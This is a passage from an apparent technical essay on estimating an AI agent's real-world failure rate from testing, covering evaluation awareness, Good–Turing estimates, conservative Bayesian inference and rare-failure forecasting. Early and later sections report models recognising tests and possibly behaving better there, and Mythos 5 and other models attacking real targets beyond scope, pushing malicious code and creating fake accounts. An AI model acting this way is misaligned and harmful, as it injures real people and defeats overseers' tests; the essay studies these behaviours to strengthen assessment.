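All of this assumes that an agent treats a test session like a real one. If it can tell them apart and acts on the difference, its test record may not be evidence of how it behaves with customers, even if the sessions within each group are exchangeable.

Models can often tell an evaluation from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues showed complete sessions to GPT-5.2 and asked it which of the two each came from. It classified 5.4% of real sessions and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with 98.9% to 100% of sessions from standard evaluations. Obvious clues such as exam-style questions seemed to explain most of its answers. These figures measure what a model can recognise when asked, and it might not use that ability while working.

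If an agent did use it, a clean record could be very misleading. Suppose the agent never fails when it recognises a test and otherwise fails once in 1,000 sessions. If it recognises 99% of the developer's 200,000 tests, only 2,000 tests could expose it, and it has a 14% chance of passing them all. If it also mistakes 5% of customer sessions for tests, it would fail about 19,000 times in the year, although the clean record would seem to limit failures on the tested kinds of session to about 300. Replaying 5,000 customer sessions would be more likely to expose the agent than running the 200,000 tests. If it took only 5% of the replayed sessions for tests, its chance of passing them all would be below 1%.

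Recognition may already be distorting comparisons between models. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

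Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of runs, and its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) in only 2% of its runs, but Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore couldn't determine how much of the decline came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. Anthropic and AISI disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Until someone resolves this, an assessor shouldn't treat 0.3% as the rate to expect in real use.

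During the original attack, Mythos 5 had described its targets as simulated. To test whether this belief caused the attack, Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the session, without internet access, from just before the model submitted its code. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked directly, that an attack would cause harm and was out of scope. Yet it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 edits. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

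This may be reassuring, at least about testing, because an agent that attacks whether or not it has been told the target is real will also attack in a simulation, where developers can catch it. The replay doesn't quite establish this, because it was itself a simulation and the model may have doubted what it was told. Järviniemi and colleagues thought such doubts were too rare in Mythos 5 to undermine their main findings, but they excluded GPT-6 Astra from this part of the study because it suspected a simulation so often.

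A model's beliefs about its situation can also affect how it behaves. It may behave better than usual if it suspects someone is checking its conduct, and worse if it thinks its targets are imaginary. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which testers told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a configuration error had connected the models to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. An office agent that mistakes a real payment for an exercise could be more dangerous than its tests suggested, or than it would be if it never recognised tests.

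Bad behaviour in a test is therefore stronger evidence than good behaviour. A pass does little to distinguish an agent that is careful everywhere from one that is careful only when it recognises a test, whereas a failure is evidence that the agent is neither. Järviniemi and colleagues accordingly recommend treating misbehaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model has said that it is in a simulation.

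To correct a test result for a model's recognition that it is being tested, an assessor would need to know how much that recognition changes behaviour, but published figures mostly show how common it is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The essay objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, the assessor can't tell whether to raise or lower the test's failure rate.

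Realistic replays reduce the problem of recognition, but their graders still have to notice misbehaviour, and they often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports the institute's own tests, which suggest that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. When Williams and colleagues hid the reasoning from their graders in the WildChat replays, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. But none of their 20 categories covered a model trying to hide its misbehaviour from a grader.

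## Estimating how much remains unseen

Replaying old logs can reduce u, the share of deployment sessions whose kind never appeared in testing, but the developer still has to estimate what remains. The estimate uses a count of the kinds that appeared in testing exactly once, so it doesn't require a list of the unseen kinds, which nobody can make.

### The Good–Turing estimate

Alan Turing developed the method during the Second World War while breaking the codes of Enigma, the German navy's encryption machine. McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators* that part of each key was a three-letter sequence an operator picked from a book. Operators tended to pick sequences that someone had already used, such as the one at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know how likely it was that the current sequence had appeared before.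 His colleague I. J. Good published the analysis in 1953.

Take one test session out of the 200,000 and ask whether any of the others is of the same kind. If none is, that session would have been new to a developer who had seen only the others. If we repeat this for every session, the fraction that would have been new is N₁/n, where n is the number of sessions and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once. The next session is in almost the same position as a session we took out, so

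u ≈ N₁ / n.

If 400 kinds appeared exactly once in the office agent's tests, u is about 400/200,000 = 0.002, the value assumed so far.

On average, the estimate N₁/n is slightly higher than the unseen share. A kind that makes up a share p of all sessions is missing from n sessions with probability (1 − p)^n, so the expected unseen share is the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all kinds. The same kind appears exactly once with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1), so the expected value of N₁/n is the sum of p(1 − p)^(n−1). The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is almost 1 for rare kinds. McAllester and Schapire prove that the estimate is too high by at most 1/n on average, which is five in a million for the agent.

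Researchers still use the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adapts it to arbitrary facts in a language model's training data and extends it to cases where the right response is to abstain.

### How far off the estimate could be

A small average error doesn't rule out a large error in a particular test. McAllester and Schapire prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

u ≤ N₁/n + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n).

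For 95% confidence and 200,000 sessions, the second term is about 0.021, ten times the estimate. The developer could then guarantee only that u is below 0.023, which corresponds to about 450,000 sessions in the year.

This guarantee is so loose partly because it covers every possible distribution of kinds. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the worst-case mean squared error of the Good–Turing estimate is between 0.608/n and 0.617/n. For the agent, this is a typical error of about 0.0018, and no other method could guarantee one below about 0.0011. But errors of 0.0018 arise when about 40% of sessions are the only ones of their kind, compared with 0.2% for the agent. When the share is that small, the standard error is roughly √(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, where N₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice. If N₂ is 200, the standard error is 0.00014, and u probably lies between 0.0017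 and 0.0023.

A regulator who doesn't want to rely on an approximation can use a bound from *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (Maurer, 2022). Take the last m test sessions in the order they ran, and let T be the fraction whose kind had not appeared in any earlier session. The bound implies, with 95% confidence, that u is at most 2T + 8.6/m. If 280 of the last 100,000 sessions were of a new kind, u is at most 0.0057, or about 114,000 sessions. This guarantee also holds for every distribution, and it is four times tighter because new kinds had become rare by the end of the test.

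Percentage errors are harder to control. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that without assumptions about the distribution, no method can guarantee an accurate ratio of estimate to truth, even with unlimited data. Suppose every kind is common except one, which makes up one session in 200,000. The tests have a 37% chance of missing that kind. N₁ and the estimate are then both zero, though the missing kind will account for about 100 sessions in the year. There is another 37% chance that the tests meet it exactly once, and the estimate is then five in a million even though nothing remains unseen. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't establish that the tests have covered every kind.

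### How the definition of a kind changes the estimate

All these figures depend on how the developer sorts sessions into kinds. The table applies four definitions to the same 200,000 hypothetical sessions.

| What defines a kind | Kinds seen once | Estimated u | Unseen sessions in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The application the agent uses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The task and the tools | 400 | 0.002 | 40,000 |
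| The task, tools, file type and language | 9,000 | 0.045 | 900,000 |
| The exact wording of the request | 190,000 | 0.95 | 19 million |

The agent and its customers are the same in every row, so the expected total number of failures should be too. But the meaning of q_u, the failure probability on unseen kinds, changes. In the last row it is an average over 19 million sessions, most of them routine requests in slightly new words. An assessor who judged q_u to be 0.07 with unfamiliar tasks in mind, then multiplied it by the u in the last row, would predict 1.3 million serious failures.

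In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) measured how finer definitions of a situation affect coverage, using data from wearable sensors that recognise what a person is doing. Sorting 1,533 five-second recordings by activity gave 14 kinds. Adding the tilt of the sensor gave 44, and adding the intensity of the movement gave 78. The share of recordings in thinly covered kinds rose with each refinement, and under a still finer definition about 95% belonged to kinds with fewer than five recordings. They got the same 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis, and regard the match as evidence that the problem is general. The problem surely is general, but the match is weak evidence because any small sample will reach 95% if divided finely enough. Their reported figures also treat observed frequencies as true probabilities, which gives unseen kinds a probability of zero.

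Their threshold of five is a good idea all the same, since a single clean session reveals little about how the agent handles a kind of situation. Good–Turing extends to this case. Kinds seen exactly k times make up about (k + 1)N_{k+1}/n of future sessions, where N_{k+1} is the number of kinds seen k + 1 times. If 400, 200, 133, 100 and 80 kinds appeared once, twice, three, four and five times, then the kinds tested fewer than five times make up

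(400 + 2×200 + 3×133 + 4×100 + 5×80) / 200,000 ≈ 0.01

of future sessions, or 200,000 in the year. That is five times the number of wholly unseen ones.

Sharp boundaries between kinds are artificial for office work, and Maurer does not use them. The assessor chooses a measure of how different two sessions are and counts a future session as unseen if it is further than some distance r from every test session. The estimate of u is then the fraction of test sessions that are further than r from all the others. A larger r gives a smaller u, so the estimate depends on r as it previously did on the definition of a kind.

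Yi (2026), in *Good–Turing for neighborhoods*, asks how much future traffic will resemble something that the sample contained exactly k times. Similar groups can overlap, so one extra session may move a large region in or out of the total. Yi proves that, even with this overlap, the worst-case error is at most a constant factor larger than in the classical case. For resemblance to kinds seen exactly once in 200,000 sessions, the typical error is at most about 0.011. The proof requires the assessor to fix the measure of similarity in advance. A regulator should insist on that anyway, because a developer who chooses r after seeing the data can make u as small as it likes.

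### De Morgan's rule for a new kind

Good–Turing uses no prior. The Bayesian version of the problem is older, and statisticians call it the sampling of species, after a naturalist who explores new country and wonders whether the next animal will be of a species nobody has recorded. Laplace's rule of succession can't answer this because it needs a complete list of outcomes. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding one more category for everything not yet observed. If the assessor knew of t kinds beforehand and has watched N sessions, then

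P(next session is of a new kind) = 1 / (N + t + 1).

In *Predicting the Unpredictable*, Zabell (1992) shows that an urn can generate these probabilities. The urn starts with one ball of a different colour for each known kind, plus one black ball. We draw a ball at random and put it back. If it was coloured, we add another of the same colour, and if it was black, we add a ball of a new colour. After N draws the urn holds N + t + 1 balls, one of them black.

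With no kinds known in advance, De Morgan's rule gives the office agent a u of 1/200,001, or 100 unseen sessions in the year. Good–Turing gives 40,000. The rule goes wrong because it pays no attention to how varied the sessions have been. We can correct this by giving the black ball a weight θ instead of 1, so that

P(next session is of a new kind) = θ / (N + θ).

This is the predictive rule of the Ewens model, which Warren Ewens found in 1972 while studying genetic variation. Under this model, the expected number of one-off kinds in a large sample is close to θ. The agent met 400 one-off kinds, so we can estimate θ at about 400, which makes the chance of a new kind 400/200,400. The Bayesian and Good–Turing estimates then agree.

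The Pitman–Yor model adds a second parameter σ, between 0 and 1, and sets the probability of seeing a new kind next to (θ + σK)/(N + θ), where K is the number of kinds seen so far. Every discovery now makes further discoveries more likely, so the model suits collections with a very long tail of rare items, such as the words of a language. With θ = 0, σ = 1/2 and K = 800, the probability is again 0.002.

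The two models agree on u, but the Ewens model predicts about 1,850 new kinds during the year and the Pitman–Yor model about 7,200. The number matters if engineers can fix a fault after its first failure, because each new kind could then do only limited damage.

In principle one can estimate the number without a model. Good and Toulmin, in *The Number of New Species, and the Increase in Population Coverage*, derived a formula for a sample that grows to λ times its original size:

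expected new kinds ≈ (λ − 1)N₁ − (λ − 1)²N₂ + (λ − 1)³N₃ − …

If the developer doubled its tests, λ would be 2 and the series would be 400 − 200 + 133 − …, or about 277. For a year of deployment, λ would be 101 and the series would begin 40,000 − 2 million + 133 million, so small errors in the counts would cause huge errors in the estimate. Good and Toulmin warned that the estimate is generally useless above λ = 2 without modification, and their modifications help only up to about λ = 5.

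A forecast for the whole year therefore needs a model of the tail. The developer can compare candidate models with its test results. The Ewens model implies about 2,500 kinds in the test record, 200 of them seen twice, while the Pitman–Yor model implies 800 kinds, 100 of them seen twice. The Ewens model fits better because the record has 200 kinds seen twice (N₂ = 200), but a good fit to 200,000 sessions is limited evidence about 20 million sessions.

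### The symmetry that the species models need

An assessor who uses these models has to judge that neither the order of the sessions (exchangeability) nor the identities of the kinds matter. The assessor must therefore give the same probability to any two test records with the same number of kinds seen once, the same number seen twice, and so on. The mathematician John Kingman proved in 1978 that people who make this judgement reason as if each kind had a fixed but unknown frequency, with a prior over the whole set of frequencies. His theorem is the counterpart for unlisted kinds of de Finetti's theorem for passes and failures.

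Zabell explains why this makes sense for things nobody has thought of. A naturalist who has never heard of pandas can't have a credence about meeting one, but can still have opinions about how common the most common species will be, or how much of the population the rare species make up. The prior requires only opinions of this kind.

The species models seem easier to defend than indifference over listed cases, because they require no list and don't treat all kinds of situation as equally common. Under the principle of indifference, splitting an item on the list changes the answer, and an endless list gives no answer because equal shares of infinitely many items would all be zero.

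They also let the estimate depend on the pattern of counts. Zabell imagines a die that we know favours one face, with the other five equally likely. In 100 throws, face one comes up 20 times. If each of the others came up 16 times, face one is probably the favoured face, and its probability is about 0.2. If face two came up 40 times, face one is probably an ordinary face, and its probability is about 0.12. Carnap's rules would give face one the same probability in both cases, because they use only its count and the total.

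The symmetry still doesn't determine a prior. De Morgan's rule and the Ewens model with θ = 400 both satisfy it, but their values for u differ by a factor of 400. The assessor can choose between them here because the tests contain plenty of evidence about θ. The judgement of symmetry can also be false. A developer may know that customers will run payroll tasks at the end of the year, or that a new tool will arrive in March, and then the order and identity of the kinds both matter. The answer also still depends on how the assessor defines a kind.

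### Forecasting failures too rare for the test

Some failures happen in familiar kinds of situation, but too rarely to appear in testing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict them. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request can produce a safe answer a thousand times and a harmful one the next. The paper calls the chance that a request produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Even if no test output was harmful, the highest values of p among the test requests give some idea of how high p will be for the worst request in a larger set.

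They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and assume that the highest scores follow the tail of a Gumbel distribution, one of the three shapes that the largest values in a big sample can approach under fairly general conditions. Under this assumption, the top score rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

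On this assumption, each tenfold increase in requests multiplies −ln p for the worst request by the same factor. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a p of one in a million and the worst in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. −ln p has then fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. At 10,000 requests it should fall by another third, to 6.1, and the worst request would produce the harmful behaviour about one time in 460. At 100,000 requests it should fall to 4.1, which is about one time in 60.

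Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and measured how likely Anthropic's models were to give harmful information. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value in 86% of cases. Their experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the tests. The forecasting method also worked on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, though the researchers caution that a model's answers to these may not match what it does in open-ended work.

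The accuracy of the forecasts depended heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. Gumbel forecasts of how many requests would exceed a set danger level were off by a factor of about six or seven on average. Forecasts using a log-normal curve, also a reasonable choice, were off by a factor of between 2,000 and 11,000. Forecasts of the worst request were too low 72% of the time with the log-normal curve and 34% of the time with the Gumbel method.

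Going from the office agent's 200,000 tests to 20 million sessions is a hundredfold step, within the range already tried. But the developer would have to repeat each long session many times to measure p, and the method fails if a separate mechanism causes the worst failures. Suppose one request in 10,000 contains a trigger that makes the agent fail half the time. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of missing every such request. If the test misses them, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary requests, and the line through those scores doesn't account for the trigger. A deployment of 100,000 requests would include about ten that contain it.

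### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

Repeated sampling is expensive when p is small. If a request produces harm once in 10,000 times, 500 samples have only a 5% chance of including a harmful output, so the usual estimate is zero. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), use a standard remedy called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that resembles the original but produces harmful outputs much more often. They sample from the unsafe version and then correct for the change by giving each output o a weight:

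P(harm) ≈ average of [1 if o is harmful, otherwise 0] × P_original(o) / P_unsafe(o).

Suppose 100 of 500 outputs from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is 2,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The estimated probability that the original model produces a harmful output is then (100/500) × (1/2,000), or one in 10,000. In tests of misuse and misaligned behaviour, Angell and colleagues used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching results, and could estimate probabilities near one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

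This could let Jones and colleagues make their forecasts with much less compute, and they suggest importance sampling themselves. Its main weakness is that it relies on the unsafe version failing in the same ways as the original. If the original model can cause harm in a way that the unsafe version almost never does, the samples will probably not include it and the estimate will be too low. The method also gives the probability of harm only for a particular request, so somebody must first have thought of that request.

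### Estimating risk without finding a bad input

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes removing that requirement. The researchers imagine an AI engineering assistant and a detector that flags catastrophic suggestions. Even billions of sampled requests might not trigger the detector, so the researchers want to use the network's structure to calculate the chance that a request would.

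In their example, the detector flags a suggestion only if it is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. If researchers could find the internal feature responsible for each of the 20, and each feature were active in one request out of 100, the chance that all 20 were active would be (1/100)^20, or 10^−40. To apply the idea to a real network, one starts with a distribution of inputs, approximates the distribution of activity in the first layer, uses that to approximate the distribution in the second, and continues to the output.

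The multiplication is valid only if the features are independent. If one unusual type of request activated all 20 together, the chance could be as high as one in 100. An AI system that deliberately chose to cause harm would produce this kind of link between features. The Alignment Research Center hopes its methods can detect such systems, because it expects such systems to behave catastrophically far more often than harmless ones. In its experiments so far, its methods have not outperformed importance sampling.

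UK AISI's research agenda *Probabilistic Methods* lists estimating very low probabilities as an open problem. Such estimates are especially important for systems that might try to evade supervision, because these systems could misbehave only in the rare cases where they expect supervisors to miss it. The agenda defines the problem starting from a "formally specified input distribution", which nobody has for the office agent.

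### When future sessions come from a different source

Every method here assumes that future situations are drawn from the same source as the sample. Jones and colleagues state this assumption and note that real attackers may adapt their requests to the model and that users may find new uses for it.

Good–Turing's assumption can fail unnoticed. If the developer's staff wrote the sessions, N₁/n estimates how often the staff's next session would be of a new kind, and customers may be far more inventive. Kaur pointed out that test writers also tend to produce many variants from one template. If each template yields 25 sessions of the same kind, no kind appears exactly once and the estimate of u is zero, no matter how much the templates leave out.

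Measuring u directly on customer sessions is safer. If a pilot has 5,000 randomly chosen customer sessions and 10 are of a kind absent from the tests, u is about 0.002, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.001 to 0.004. This estimate applies to later customers only if they resemble the pilot customers and the tools stay the same.

Even an exact value of u would contain no information about q_u.

### Anthropic's test incidents

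Some kinds of situation are rare but have a high failure rate. One example is the four supposedly simulated cybersecurity exercises that a configuration error had connected to the real internet. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed three of the incidents in July 2026, and Anthropic later found the fourth.

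Anthropic considers the case of Claude Mythos 5 the most worrying. The model published a harmful software package on PyPI, a widely used public library of Python packages. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised its target was a real company but assumed the exercise permitted the attack. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped once it realised they were real, but in most reruns it continued.

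Such cases were very rare, so someone estimating how often models meet situations like these would have arrived at a very low rate. Anthropic found the first three incidents, which involved six test runs, by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have had internet access. A later search of about 481 million transcripts of many types found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

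An assessor could not have predicted the high failure rate in such situations from their rarity. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the newer models acted only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. It also thinks such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack, so an assessor shouldn't use 80% as the office agent's q_u.

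The incidents also violated the assumption of independent draws. One outside partner built all four exercises, and a single setup mistake can change the conditions of many sessions at once. Four of the seven runs attacked the same target.

Whether the situation was new depends on how broadly we define a kind of situation. Anthropic had run many cybersecurity exercises before release, so under a broad definition it had tested this kind thoroughly. But it had never tested an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests, so this kind of situation now has a measured failure rate. Anthropic thinks other gaps probably remain. Counting the kinds of situation seen only once may help estimate how often untested kinds will arise, but their failure rate still has to come from a prior.

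## Working with a set of priors

An assessor who can't defend a full prior for q_u, the failure probability on unseen kinds of situation, may be able to defend part of one. Records of earlier agents might justify 80% confidence that q_u is at most 0.01, without justifying any particular way to spread the probability above and below that figure. Many priors fit such a statement. The assessor can keep them all, as a credal set, and check which conclusions hold for every prior in it.

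### Conservative Bayesian inference

Reliability engineers introduced a method of this type, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), in 2011. The assessor states the defensible part of the prior, chooses a claim, updates every prior consistent with the stated part, and reports the lowest support any of them gives the claim. Zhao and colleagues derived the formulas for self-driving cars, which also apply to the office agent.

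For the kinds of situation seen in testing, the developer wants to claim that the failure probability q_s is below p = 1 in 100,000. It can defend a confidence θ that q_s is at most ε = 1 in a million. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on the record of similar systems that engineers checked in the same way. The assessor takes the fraction of those systems that later proved as good as hoped, then lowers it to allow for doubts about the data.

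The worst prior has to put probability θ somewhere between 0 and ε. A clean record is least likely at the top of that range, so all of θ goes at exactly ε. The remaining 1 − θ goes just above p. If it were between ε and p, it would count in favour of the claim. If it were far above p, 200,000 clean sessions would almost eliminate it. The worst prior therefore has only two points, and after n clean sessions the confidence in the claim is

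θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

With n = 200,000, a clean record has a probability of about 0.82 at the lower point and 0.14 at the upper one. A clean record therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by about six.

| Prior confidence θ that q_s is at most 1 in a million | Worst-case confidence that q_s is below 1 in 100,000 | Clean sessions needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
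| 0.9 | 98% | 83,000 |
| 0.5 | 86% | 327,000 |
| 0.1 | 40% | 571,000 |

For comparison, a uniform prior gives 86% and Jeffreys' prior gives 95%, whatever the developer knows about the agent. The classical rule of three requires 300,000 clean sessions for 95% confidence, so CBI can require less testing than standard methods if the prior evidence is strong. Zhao and colleagues found the same for cars. To claim that a car is as safe as a human driver, the classical method requires 275 million miles without a fatality. CBI requires 69 million if the assessor was already 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver, and 476 million if the assessor was 10% confident.

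Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain that the two-point prior is one that the assessor's evidence can't rule out. The assessor believes only the partial statement, not that q_s must be one of exactly two values. No number of clean sessions will support a claim that q_s is below 1 in a million, because the worst prior the evidence allows puts probability θ at exactly that value.

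Salako and Muhammad also measured how much the shape of a full prior affects the number of trials needed. With a uniform prior, an assessor needs 4,602 clean trials to be 99% sure that the next 46 will be clean. They then kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rate, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and allowed any shape within each range. The assessor now needed 46,861 clean trials. An assessor who used the uniform prior but could defend only the three probabilities would therefore run about 42,000 too few trials.

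A single failure greatly reduces the worst-case confidence. If the agent fails once in the 200,000 sessions, the worst prior moves the probability θ to the lowest failure rate the assessor considers possible, because a failure is least likely there. If the assessor can rule out rates below 1 in 10 million, the worst-case confidence for θ = 0.9 falls from 98% to 39%. If the assessor can't rule out any rate, however low, the confidence falls to zero.

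The method also extends to updates. Suppose the developer replaces the tested agent with a new version and is 99% confident that the new version is at least as reliable. With θ = 0.9 and no tests of the new version, the worst-case confidence in the claim is 97%. If the developer is only 80% confident that the new version is at least as reliable, the worst-case confidence drops to 73%.

### A bound for unseen kinds of situation

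No test sessions bear on q_u, so the worst case there is simple. If the assessor is 80% confident that q_u is at most 0.01, the worst prior puts 80% at exactly 0.01 and 20% at certain failure:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.208.

With an unseen share u of 0.002, this adds about 4 in 10,000 to the failure rate, or 8,320 serious failures in the year. All but 320 come from the 20% of the prior about which the assessor knows nothing. Tightening the bound on q_u to 0.001 at the same 80% confidence would therefore only reduce the total to 8,032. Raising the confidence in the original bound to 99% would reduce the total to 796.

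A regulator who accepts at most 200 failures would want 99.6% confidence that q_u is at most 0.001. That much confidence is hard to justify with a prior based on a few earlier agents. A handful of relevant sessions would help much more, because even one clean session rules out certain failure. Suppose the developer samples sessions of unseen kinds at random from a pilot with customers. After ten clean sessions, the prior with the highest mean has its 20% at a failure probability of about 0.11 instead of at certain failure, and the expected number of failures falls to about 720. After 100 clean sessions, the expected number is about 430. It can't go below 400, because 80% of the prior stays at 0.01.

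### Priors that only seem cautious

Zhao and colleagues show that an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for everything, because the worst prior depends on the claim. Suppose θ = 0.5 and the assessor wants the highest expected failure rate after 200,000 clean sessions. The worst prior puts half its probability at 1 in a million and the other half at about 7 in a million, a failure rate high enough to matter but low enough to be plausible after a clean test. If the assessor reuses this prior for the claim that q_s is below 10 in a million, the confidence is 100%, because both points satisfy the claim. The correct worst-case figure is 86%. Any error from reusing a prior this way is optimistic, because by definition no prior gives a worse result than the worst one for the claim.

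The calculations so far assumed that sessions fail independently. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, examined what happens if an assessor has a small doubt about this assumption. In their model, λ is the probability that the session after a failure also fails. If λ equals the ordinary failure probability, sessions are independent. If λ is 1, a system either passes a whole series of tests or fails all of it, so a long clean run provides hardly any evidence about later use.

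This could happen if all the test tasks were easy for the agent, or if the grader couldn't recognise a serious failure. Let φ be the prior probability that failures cluster. For a clean record, the worst prior puts φ on a system that misses the target and has λ = 1, which makes the confidence

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ − φ)(1 − p)^n + φ(1 − p)].

The last term doesn't shrink as n grows. With θ = 0.9 and φ = 0.01, the office agent's worst-case confidence is 97% after 200,000 clean sessions and peaks at 98% after about 440,000. It then falls to 92% after 2 million and 38% after 5 million. Even an agent that fails once in a million sessions has less than a 1% chance of passing 5 million in a row, so the assessor should start to suspect the test.

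Even a small prior probability of clustering can greatly weaken a bound. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, a system passes 100,000 tests. The 99% upper bound on its failure probability is 0.000047 if the tests are certainly independent, but 0.1 if the assessor gives clustering a prior probability of 0.35%. A few early failures can help in the long run because they prove that the test can reveal failures. With enough further passes, the confidence can then approach 100%. Evidence that the system might be perfect also helps. If the 90% were confidence in a failure probability of exactly zero, clean sessions would never lower the result, which would level off at about 99%.

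Missing detail in the records can cause similar trouble. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a car's safety monitor that can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Whether the log separates the two types makes a very large difference after one failure, though none before. In one case, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about a thousand times as many further failure-free trials to regain 95% confidence as an assessor who knew only that something had failed.

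The office agent shows why. With one failure in the log and the type unrecorded, the worst-case confidence was 39%, on the assumption that even a good agent fails at least once in 10 million sessions. If the failure were identified in the log as a payment to the wrong account, the worst-case confidence would be zero. The assumption sets a minimum only for the total failure rate, so it allows a prior in which a good agent sometimes leaks files but never misdirects a payment. Under that prior, the failure proves that the agent isn't good. The assessor can avoid this result by finding evidence that even good agents make each type of mistake at some minimum rate. If the log omits the type, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every combination of types that could have occurred and reporting the lowest.

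These findings limit what "conservative" can mean in a safety case. CBI gives the worst-case result for a stated claim, partial prior, model and set of data, so a regulator needs to see all four. If any of them is wrong, the result may not be conservative.

### Imprecise probabilities

CBI uses a credal set to check a claim. Some philosophers and statisticians go further and hold that a rational person's opinion can itself be a set of probabilities. The philosopher Anna Mahtani traces versions of this idea from Keynes in 1921 to the statistician Peter Walley, whose *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991) developed it into a full theory.

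Walley changed de Finetti's betting test by allowing a gap between buying and selling prices. Suppose the evidence puts the chance of a serious failure in an unseen session between 1% and 20%. The assessor would pay up to $1 for a ticket that pays $100 if that failure occurs, would sell the ticket for $20 or more, and would do neither at prices in between. Nobody can make a Dutch book against the assessor as long as at least one coherent probability fits all the prices.

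The philosopher James Joyce defended sets of probabilities in 2010 on the ground that evidence is often too thin to justify an exact number. We might know that one coin is fair, but only that another's chance of heads is somewhere from 5% to 95%. Using a credence of 0.5 for both hides this difference. With a set of probabilities, we can use 0.5 for the fair coin and the whole range for the other. An exact prior for q_u, such as 0.07, has the same problem because it looks like a measurement.

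When evidence arrives, the person drops any prior that gave it a probability of zero and updates the rest by Bayes' theorem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities*. Acting on the result also requires a decision rule, and a common one is maximin, which selects the option with the best worst-case expected value. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes AI agents that choose actions this way, on the reasoning that some uncertainty shouldn't be averaged away. CBI is a special case in which the only options are to accept or reject the software.

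### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational people always have exact credences. He objects to ranges of credences because of what people who have them would do, though his opening example makes ranges look attractive. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag, and we have to say how likely the next object is to be another tube of toothpaste. Few people would think the evidence supports an exact number like 0.37.

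Suppose the regulator's credence that the office agent will fail in its first month runs from 10% to 80%. Someone offers two bets, one straight after the other:

- Bet A wins $15 if the agent fails and loses $10 if it doesn't.
- Bet B loses $10 if the agent fails and wins $15 if it doesn't.

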